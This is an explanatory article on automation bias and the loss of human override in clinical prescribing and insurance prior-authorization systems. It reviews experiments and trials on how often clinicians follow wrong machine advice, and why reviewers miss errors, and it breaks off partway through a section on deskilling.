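# Automation bias and the loss of the human override in clinical and insurance decision systems

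## What does it mean to take the human out of a clinical or insurance decision?

Automation bias is people's tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, so that its errors pass into their own decisions. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since found it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis and other settings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In health care, the usual guard against a machine's error is a doctor, nurse, or physician on an insurer's staff who can look at the case and decide otherwise. An override is that person's power to replace the machine's decision before it takes effect.

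Pilot programmes in Utah let software renew certain prescriptions without a human, and insurers' software often makes coverage decisions with no human involvement, according to the health-policy organisation KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). A system is unattended when its decision takes effect without anyone having examined the case. People may still oversee such a system in a looser sense. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what a system does. By this definition, a manager who reads a monthly error rate is monitoring the system, but she cannot override the decision in any of the cases included in that rate.

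In insurance, prior authorization is an insurer's approval that a doctor must obtain before giving a treatment, or before the insurer will pay for it. Utilization review is the wider practice of assessing whether care is medically necessary, which an insurer may do before, during or after the care. A denial is a refusal to cover care, and an appeal is a request for the insurer to reconsider. KFF notes that if the insurer upholds the denial, people with private coverage can take the case to external review by a body independent of the plan.

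### Two cases under four arrangements

Two hypothetical cases show where a human could override the software, first when it wrongly favors approval and then when it wrongly favors refusal. In the first, a woman's prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, is about to run out. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood, and last month's laboratory result, already in her file, shows that her potassium is too high. The software misses the result and outputs "renew". In the second, a man's doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI scan of his lower back. The attached note records new weakness in one leg, which is a reason to scan soon, but the software reads only the form, which has no field for the weakness, and gives the request a poor rating.

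It helps to split each case into the four steps that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the woman, these are an estimate that the drug is still safe for her, a suggestion to renew it, the choice to renew it, and the arrival of the prescription at the pharmacy. An override has to come before execution.

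When software only advises, a person still makes the decision. A doctor sees the software's suggestion in a patient's file and chooses whether to write the prescription. Nothing happens until she acts, so she can override the software by choosing something else. An insurer's physician has the same freedom when reviewing a scan request alongside the software's rating. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images fails another condition and remains a device. The review condition concerns what the software is for, so meeting it does not show that a particular doctor checked the patient's test results before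 following a recommendation.

The software can also prepare the renewal itself and place it in a queue, where the doctor approves or rejects it. The doctor can still override every renewal, but approval is now the default because it takes one click, while disagreeing means opening the file, finding a reason and writing something else. Similarly, at the insurer, the software drafts the denial of the scan and a physician signs it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this kind of control as the strongest and the slowest, and warn that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. They imagine a reviewer of loan decisions who receives about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each over eight hours. Review becomes nominal when the person who signs the decision lacks the time, information or freedom to change it, but an organisation chart doesn't show whether this has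 happened.

Under a third arrangement, the machine acts on most cases alone and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives an example from adverse event reporting, in which a model processes most non-serious reports and flags those it cannot resolve, such as a report whose seriousness or cause is unclear. A person can override the model only in the flagged cases. In the woman's case, the software flags nothing about the renewal, so the prescription goes out. A pharmacist might still query it at the counter, but nobody has examined the decision to renew.

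Whether the man gets his scan depends partly on which decisions the software can make by itself. EviCore, a company owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews prior authorization requests for plans covering about 100 million people. Its software can approve a request but cannot deny one, and only a doctor can issue a final denial, according to ProPublica, which investigated the company with the Capitol Forum. EviCore's orientation slides for doctors say that a nurse reviews the request, then a physician, and that the requesting doctor can argue the case at a "peer-to-peer" stage. Under that rule, the poor rating sends the man's request to people who may notice the leg weakness. Requiring human review for denials but not for approvals is a sensible precaution for the patient when approval means a scan. It would not protect the woman, because in her case the harm comes from an approval.

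Finally, the machine may act on every case, and people may afterwards review all the decisions, a sample, or only those that prompt an appeal or complaint. Nobody can override a decision before it takes effect. If a reviewer finds the potassium result on Thursday, the clinic can telephone the woman and stop the drug, but she will have been taking it since Monday. The man receives a denial letter and can appeal if he or his doctor thinks it is worth the trouble, but he waits for his scan in the meantime. Later review can correct a decision and improve the software for future patients.

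Writers on oversight describe a person as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set goals and look at totals. These labels are loose. *AI and Human Oversight*, for example, reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems. A hospital or insurer can also run several arrangements at once, so it is more useful to ask whether a person could have changed a particular decision before it reached the patient.

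### How a threshold sorts the cases

In the third arrangement, the software usually gives each case a score, the operator sets a cut-off, and cases on one side of it go to a person. A clinical score may measure risk, in which case patients with high scores go to a doctor. An insurer's score may measure the chance of approval, in which case requests with low scores go to review. The two are easier to compare if the insurer's score is expressed as doubt, so that a request with a 95% chance of approval carries 5% doubt. A sub-threshold case is one whose score for risk or doubt is too low to send it to a person, so the machine's decision stands.

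ProPublica's reporting on EviCore shows how a cut-off score can determine whether a person reviews a request. Former employees said that the software might give one request a 75% chance of approval and another 95%. If the company sends everything below 95% to review, a request that scores 80% goes to a nurse and perhaps a doctor. If it sends only requests below 75%, the software approves the same request immediately. Five former employees said that the company could adjust the setting to send more requests to review, and that more review meant a higher chance of denials. A Cigna spokesperson replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care and to reduce paperwork for doctors. The account rests largely on unnamed sources, but any threshold works the way they describe. Their account also contradicts the common assumption that sending a case to a person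 must favour the patient.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prescription renewals are unsafe, and the software that screens them has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the unsafe renewals and, by mistake, 95 of the 950 safe ones. The doctor has 140 files to read, and 5 unsafe renewals go out without a doctor seeing them. If the clinic finds 140 files too many, it might raise the cut-off for flagging a renewal, so that sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity rises to 98%. The doctor then has 54 files to read, but 15 unsafe renewals go out unseen. The higher cut-off reduces the doctor's reading and lets more unsafe renewals through, without changing how well the software can distinguish safe renewals from unsafe ones.

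Both measures require someone to know which cases were truly unsafe, and an insurer's score can be an unreliable guide to that. KFF describes insurers' AI as using patterns in past claims to predict coverage decisions. Such a score may predict very accurately what the insurer would have decided and still be wrong about what the patient needs, because the past decisions include whatever mistakes earlier reviewers made.

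### Where the idea of automation bias came from

A person who reads the flagged files can make two kinds of error by relying on the software. A commission error is following its wrong advice. For example, the doctor sees "renew" and renews, although the potassium result in the file shows that she shouldn't. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. If the software normally warns her about blood results but this time doesn't, she may never open the laboratory page.

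The distinction comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are electronic displays, fly simulated scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable, but this made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who reported their own sense of accountability, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about any reviewer's account of what she checked.

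*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a cleaner test in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives for responding to them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave a directive that contradicted the instruments.

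Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. They guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not seem to explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

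Comparison with the unaided group separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. That group missed 0.18 out of six, so the aid accounts for the additional misses in the aided group. Automation bias is harder to separate from complacency, which means not monitoring at all. A complacent doctor approves the renewal without opening the file, whereas a doctor under automation bias may read the potassium result, see that it conflicts with the software's suggestion, and decide that there is probably a reason for it. Skitka could show that the omissions did not come from general carelessness among the students, since the unaided group stayed alert. But Skitka could not tell from the number of wrong directives followed how many students had looked at the gauge first. Hospital and insurance records have the same limitation, because the form is signed in either case.

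In a follow-up simulator study with 144 students, some worked in pairs, with the second person also responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. Some later accounts, including one by Darapaneni and colleagues, describe the participants in this research as flight crews, but they were students earning course credit. Their error rates do not carry over to doctors, whom other researchers have tested directly.

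### What removing the reviewer changes

Despite its errors, the aided group did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the students working alone. The aid itself was right on 88 of the 100 events. By the averages in Skitka's report, the students corrected the aid on 5.64 of the 12 events it got wrong, but they got 4.97 wrong of the 88 it got right. Having a person there added about two-thirds of a correct response per 100 events. The experiment didn't test the aid without a student, and missing a button press in a simulator is not much like writing a bad prescription, so the figure itself shouldn't be generalized far. But the same calculation, the errors a person corrects minus the errors they introduce, applies to the woman's renewal and the man's scan.

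Removing the human reviewer ends automation bias in individual decisions, because no human judgement remains for the machine to influence. It also removes the override, so every machine error the reviewer would have caught now reaches the patient, while every correct decision the reviewer would have wrongly overturned now stands. Whether this prevents more errors than it lets through depends on the software, the reviewer and the working conditions. Finding out requires testing the machine alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases.

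Even then, a single error total can mislead, because the errors that disappear may differ in kind from those that replace them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested clinicians using software that withholds its output on cases where it is unsure. Withholding the output reduced errors overall but increased false negatives, in which a sick patient is judged healthy. A clinic that counted only its total errors would have recorded an improvement.

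## How often do clinicians accept a wrong recommendation?

Research on clinicians, like Skitka's experiment with students, needs an unaided comparison group, because a doctor who gives the software's wrong answer might have given it anyway. Published rates of wrong answers after wrong advice range from about 6% to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the comparisons the studies made and the denominators they used.

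### How researchers count accepted errors

In a constructed example, software misreads a heart tracing and shows its reading to 100 doctors, 50 of whom then get the tracing wrong. Another 100 doctors read the tracing without software and 40 get it wrong, so the wrong advice accounts for about 10 of the 50 errors. A third group of 100 doctors sees a correct reading, and only 10 get it wrong. The groups given wrong and right advice differ by 40 errors, but 30 of those reflect the help that right advice gives. Researchers who compare only these two groups can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the lost benefit of right advice.

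One simulation study of 223 health professionals allowed all three comparisons. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied a task closer to the lisinopril renewal. Wrong prescribing alerts led to both omission and commission errors, and participants made far fewer errors when the alerts were right.

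Researchers can also ask the same person a question before and after showing the software's output, and count the answers that change from right to wrong. In her doctoral thesis on automation bias, Kate Goddard calls such a switch a negative consultation. She considers it the clearest measure of the bias, because a count of all wrong answers after wrong advice includes people who had the wrong answer before they saw the advice. But people sometimes change an answer on a second look even without advice, so this method can count switches that the software didn't cause.

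The switching rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a doctor reads 200 cases and the software is wrong on 40. Her first answer is right on 25 of those 40, but she switches to the software's wrong answer on 10 of those 25. She has switched on 5% of all cases, but on 40% of the cases in which the software could have misled her. Most published rates are percentages of all cases, which is partly why they look reassuringly small.

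*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse after a language model gave a biased response, with an odds ratio of about 46 (95% confidence interval about 6 to nearly 5,900). This result cannot be used as a rate of accepting wrong recommendations, because the interval is very wide and the outcome counts physicians who sensibly ignored the model together with those it misled.

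### Where the 26% comes from

Articles on automation bias in medicine often state that wrong computer advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The figure comes from a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), and the calculation is in Goddard's thesis. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, mistakenly credit the figure to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera.

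Goddard's search found 13,821 papers. The 74 that met her criteria came mainly from health care and aviation. She pooled only the four whose methods were similar enough to combine, all from health care. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) tested people reading electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's incorrect interpretation. Sowan (2006) asked nurses to find errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

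| Study | Task | Wrong decisions with faulty computer output | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | Heart tracings | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | Heart tracings | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan | Infusion orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern | Heart tracings | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

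The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This ratio measures the relative increase in wrong decisions, not the proportion of wrong recommendations that clinicians accept. Wrong decisions rose from about 42 in 100 in the unaided groups to about 54 in 100 with faulty output, so the faulty output accounts for roughly 12 extra errors per 100 decisions. The unaided groups' high error rate also suggests that these were hard cases, in which clinicians had less chance of spotting the computer's mistake.

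The figure also comes from a small amount of old data, which makes it weak support for claims about present-day AI. In Sowan's study, the computer produced the order that the nurses were checking, which is rather different from giving a recommendation. The totals for Southern are double the 56 and 49 readings Goddard describes, probably because she counted the interpretation and the treatment decision separately. A doctor who gets one answer wrong is more likely to get the other wrong, so the interval may be a little too narrow. Southern's treatment decisions still show why the bias matters to patients. Of the 56 residents who saw the wrong interpretation, 17 recommended urgent treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

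Goddard left the switching studies out of the pooled figure because they had no control group. Friedman (1999) found that a diagnostic system led clinicians from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% of cases and from wrong to right in 12%. In Berner's study (2003), right answers became wrong in 21 of 272 cases, or 8%. The rate was 7% in Westbrook (2005), although the overall share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%. It was 11% in McKibbon (2006), where physicians chose electronic reference sources and looked up the answers themselves.

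Research on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, gave more mixed results. In four of the studies that Goddard reviewed, inaccurate software lowered readers' sensitivity and specificity. In another four, readers found more true cases but also raised more false alarms. A few teams looked for automation bias and found none. Moberg (2001) explained one such result this way: the software's false alarms generally differed from the ones human readers raise, so readers could dismiss them fairly easily. The share of errors that people accept therefore depends partly on the kind of errors the software makes.

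In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was hard to check. This challenged the common view that the bias mainly affects people doing several tasks at once, as pilots do. They also objected that researchers reported the bias in very different ways, and that few had tested its statistical significance against a control condition.

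### Radiologists and a supposed AI

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much higher error rates with mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating to show with each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

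When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3%, and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8%, and 45.5%. Experience made a substantial difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced readers then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the drop. But the figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, and include no unaided readings. If right suggestions improved the inexperienced readers' ratings, their drop of about 60 percentage points overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms might also have been hard to rate under any conditions. Still, unless those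 images were extraordinarily difficult, a fall to 19.8% is hard to explain without a strong influence from the suggestions.

### A randomized trial with ChatGPT in Pakistan

Software like this gives a radiologist a single rating, whereas a large language model can give a diagnosis and fluent reasons for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues describe a trial that tested whether doctors trained in using such models would still follow the models' mistakes.

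Researchers recruited 44 registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the other 22 to see recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

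The physicians did not have to use the recommendations and could also consult conventional diagnostic resources. About 70% of those in each group looked at ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

The score covered each physician's reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the final diagnosis. Under the scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a physician listed three possible diagnoses for each patient, with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely and named up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

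The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages probably understate the loss in the three altered cases. If they cover all six vignettes, and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the loss in the altered cases averages about 28 points. Including the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT lowers the measured loss further. This is a rough estimate from the overall result, and the losses may have varied a good deal from case to case.

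Random assignment makes it very likely that the planted errors caused the difference. It is less clear how much of the difference is harm, because no group worked without ChatGPT. If unaided physicians would have scored 80%, then going by the unadjusted averages, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 7 points and the sound advice raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no net harm, and the whole gap is the benefit of sound advice. The researchers did not ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so nobody can tell how many physicians abandoned a right answer.

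The trial has other limits. The researchers had planned for 25 physicians in each group and a case-by-case comparison of scores, so the interval looks precise largely because each person answered six times. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the bias, only that errors got through despite it. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the experimenters wrote these mistakes themselves, and a doctor would need to do the same checking to catch an equally plausible error from a newer model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

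### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object that any wrong information would have had the same effect as that seen in the Pakistani trial. A physician who reads a plausible but mistaken consultation note will often reason from it, and nobody calls that automation bias. On this view, Qazi and colleagues showed that bad information leads to bad diagnoses, but not that doctors defer to machines in particular.

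A further control arm could settle the matter by giving physicians the same flawed recommendations labelled as a colleague's opinion instead of ChatGPT's. If both groups lost about as many points, the objection would be right. If the ChatGPT group lost more, the extra loss would be due to the belief that a machine had produced the advice. The ChatGPT group might also lose less, because some doctors distrust software. The registration for *Trust or Verify?* lists only two arms, both of which received advice from ChatGPT, and the mammography experiment had no colleague arm either.

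In an earlier chest X-ray experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues did vary the label. They gave physicians diagnostic advice prepared by human experts, some of it deliberately wrong, and presented part of it as AI output. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not.

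That result favours the objection, and so does McKibbon's switching rate of 11%, since those physicians went wrong after consulting ordinary electronic references. On the other side, Goddard cites some evidence from Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) that people were predisposed to trust an automated aid more than a human one, but those people were not clinicians making diagnoses. None of the trials described here repeated Gaube's comparison with a language model, whose long and confident answers might affect doctors differently from a brief note beside an X-ray. For now, the evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians is much better than the evidence that wrong advice is harder for them to resist when it comes from a machine.

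The objection affects the explanation for why clinicians accept wrong advice more than the risk to patients. The woman with high potassium gets the wrong prescription whether her doctor trusted the software in particular or would have accepted the same advice from anyone. The source still matters to a clinic because the same software may repeat its error for every patient with a similar file, while a colleague's misjudgement usually affects the patients that colleague sees. Rodman and Zwaan have since argued that researchers should ask whether a clinician does better with AI than alone, according to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their 2026 article. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to adopt a tool, but a good average doesn't show which wrong recommendations clinicians still accept.

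### Switching and anchoring in pathology

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because some genetic tests are reliable only above a certain level. Rosbach and colleagues used this task to measure automation bias and anchoring, which most studies do not distinguish. They counted automation bias as switches from a right judgement to a wrong one. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a piece of information, whether or not that information is correct.

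Twenty-eight people who work in pathology took part, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the tumour percentage in 20 images without help, then estimated the same images at least two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers did not need to invent mistakes.

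One kind of DNA sequencing requires a level of 25%, so a judgement counted as right if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value. Across 560 assessments with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 of these they corrected an earlier mistake, and in 38 they gave up a right judgement for the AI's wrong one. The reported automation bias rate is therefore 7% (38 of 560).

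The 560 include every image on which the AI was right and every judgement that was wrong to begin with, so the share of real opportunities in which pathologists switched must be higher than 7%. But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Visual estimates of this kind vary a lot, and a pathologist who saw 28% in March might see 23% in April without any prompting. The experiment had no group that made the second estimate without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

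Anchoring calls for a different calculation. The basic formula, known as the weight of advice, is

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its number. Two hypothetical cases show how this weight differs from switching. In the first, the true value is 40%, a pathologist initially says 45%, the AI says 15%, and she settles on 30%. In the second, the true value is 30%, she initially says 30%, the AI says 10%, and she settles on 20%. The weight is 0.5 in both cases because she moved halfway toward the AI's number. Only the second case counts as automation bias, because her estimate fell below the 25% line.

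In a statistical model of the whole experiment, the participants' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44. Relying on both is not irrational in itself, because averaging two independent estimates often brings a person closer to the truth. With AI, the participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. More worryingly, the AI's prediction still influenced participants, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own first estimate.

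The two measures also responded differently to time pressure. Participants made 19 wrong switches both with and without the countdown, but the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with it, and the average error in the switched cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. The growth in error is suggestive at best, because each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely in both. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less, which agrees with the mammography results.

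Estimates became more accurate overall, but switches to the AI's side of the 25% threshold introduced nine more errors than they corrected. That difference would matter to a laboratory that uses the threshold to decide whether to run a test.

### From the experiment to the clinic

A hospital can't work out from these percentages how many of its own patients will be harmed, because that also depends on how often the software is wrong. The error rates in the experiments were artificially high. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of Dratsch's experiment and for half the cases in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial. If a tool in daily use is wrong once in 200 cases, its users may stop checking and accept a larger share of its errors than the volunteers did. Or the rare error may be so odd that they notice it at once. Researchers can't determine which would happen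 from a short experiment, because it can't reproduce the months of mostly correct output that clinicians would see first.

A vignette also puts the relevant facts in front of the reader. In a written test, the doctor would read the woman's potassium result in the text, but in a clinic the doctor would have to open the laboratory page to find it. Vignettes are therefore more informative about commission errors than about omission errors. They also leave out things that could help the doctor, such as asking the patient a question or ordering another blood test. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than a conversation in which the facts come out gradually.

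Volunteers may be more careful than they would be at work, because they know that researchers are watching, or less careful, because no patient depends on them. Rosbach and colleagues concede that their participants may have been less diligent than usual. They also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, which a 10-second timer does not imitate very well.

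Some evidence comes from the treatment of patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. These figures are closer to what a hospital wants to know than the experimental results are. But unlike in the experiments, nobody recorded what the clinicians would have concluded from the tracing alone, so some of them may have made the same mistake without the computer. To find out, a hospital would have to ask its doctors for their own reading before showing them the software's.

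## Why do reviewers miss machine errors, and what helps them catch more?

To check the software's suggestion to renew the woman's lisinopril, her doctor has to open the laboratory page, find the potassium result and recognise that it is too high, whereas accepting the suggestion takes one click. If the last hundred suggestions were fine, checking also seems like a waste of time.

### The effort of checking

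A randomized experiment with 2,784 participants varied the effort needed to correct an AI (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Participants reviewed an AI's suggested answers in an annotation task, and some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. This requirement made people engage less with the task and accept more wrong suggestions. Attitudes mattered even more, as people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. The task was not medical, but people reviewing a queue of drafted renewals also face extra work when they find an error.

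People save effort with a chatbot by skimming its answers. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with several kinds of AI support. The clinicians readily typed in details about the patient, but then scanned the language model's answer for one point that confirmed what they were thinking and moved on. They engaged more critically when the researchers laid out the model's reasoning visually, or had them address the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. A study of 12 people can't show how many errors this habit lets through.

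People also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The potassium result takes a minute to find, but to check the poor rating on the man's scan request, a reviewer would have to read the attached note, notice the leg weakness and perhaps telephone his doctor. A clinic could make agreeing with the software take as much work as disagreeing, for example by having the doctor type in the latest potassium value before she approves a renewal. That would probably catch the error in the woman's case, but it would add the same work to every safe renewal.

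### Workload and time pressure

There is limited direct evidence that busy clinics cause reviewers to miss machine errors, though they are often blamed. Qazi and colleagues list time pressure, fatigue, and financial incentives for speed among the causes of automation bias in the registration of their second trial, but the trial did not vary any of them. In Rosbach's pathology experiment, a 10-second countdown made participants rely more on the AI's estimates but did not increase how often they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

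A heavy workload may lead reviewers to miss errors by affecting how they choose what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had psychologists and computer scientists check an AI's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the AI was weak and looking there, or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers recorded how people felt about these strategies, not how many grading errors each one caught, so checking borderline cases may have been more satisfying without catching more errors.

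### Errors that seldom appear

People are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

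A doctor who reviews good software is in a similar position to these radiologists, although they were looking for cancers rather than a machine's mistakes. Suppose she reads 1,000 renewals and misses errors at the rates in that study. If the software gets 50 renewals wrong, she misses 12% of them, and 6 reach patients. If better software gets 5 wrong, she misses 30%, and 1 or 2 reach patients. The patients are safer with the better software, but the doctor reads 1,000 files to stop 3 or 4 errors instead of 44. She may well start to read them less carefully, which would raise her miss rate further.

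### Advice that arrives first

A doctor who sees "renew" before she opens the file may look for reasons to renew as she reads it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether the order matters. They showed 12 images of skin conditions to each of 153 primary care physicians and 623 people with no medical background. The lay participants had to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a skin cancer, while the physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Others saw the prediction with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden.

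Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI got wrong. Among lay people, the share who were deferential averaged 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that also read a language model's explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

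The label is crude, however. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. If they did equally badly on the two or three images that the AI got wrong, roughly three-quarters of physicians who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect either way.

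### Weak accountability

A reviewer may also check less because she doesn't expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made participants in a simulated flight task accountable for different things. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But in the earlier cockpit study, telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference.

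The results may conflict because students and professionals differ, or because the pilots already felt accountable for the aircraft, so the experimenters' instruction may have added nothing. Either way, it matters what a person has to answer for. A doctor who signs a decision is formally responsible for it, but if her manager sees only how many cases she closes in a day, as can happen under productivity pressure at an insurer, in practice she answers for speed. Faas and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state, and the motivation to do the job properly, none of which a signature supplies.

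### Loss of skill

The other causes operate while the doctor is looking at a case, but over a longer period she may also lose the ability to judge cases. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the video during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the centres used the software for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date.

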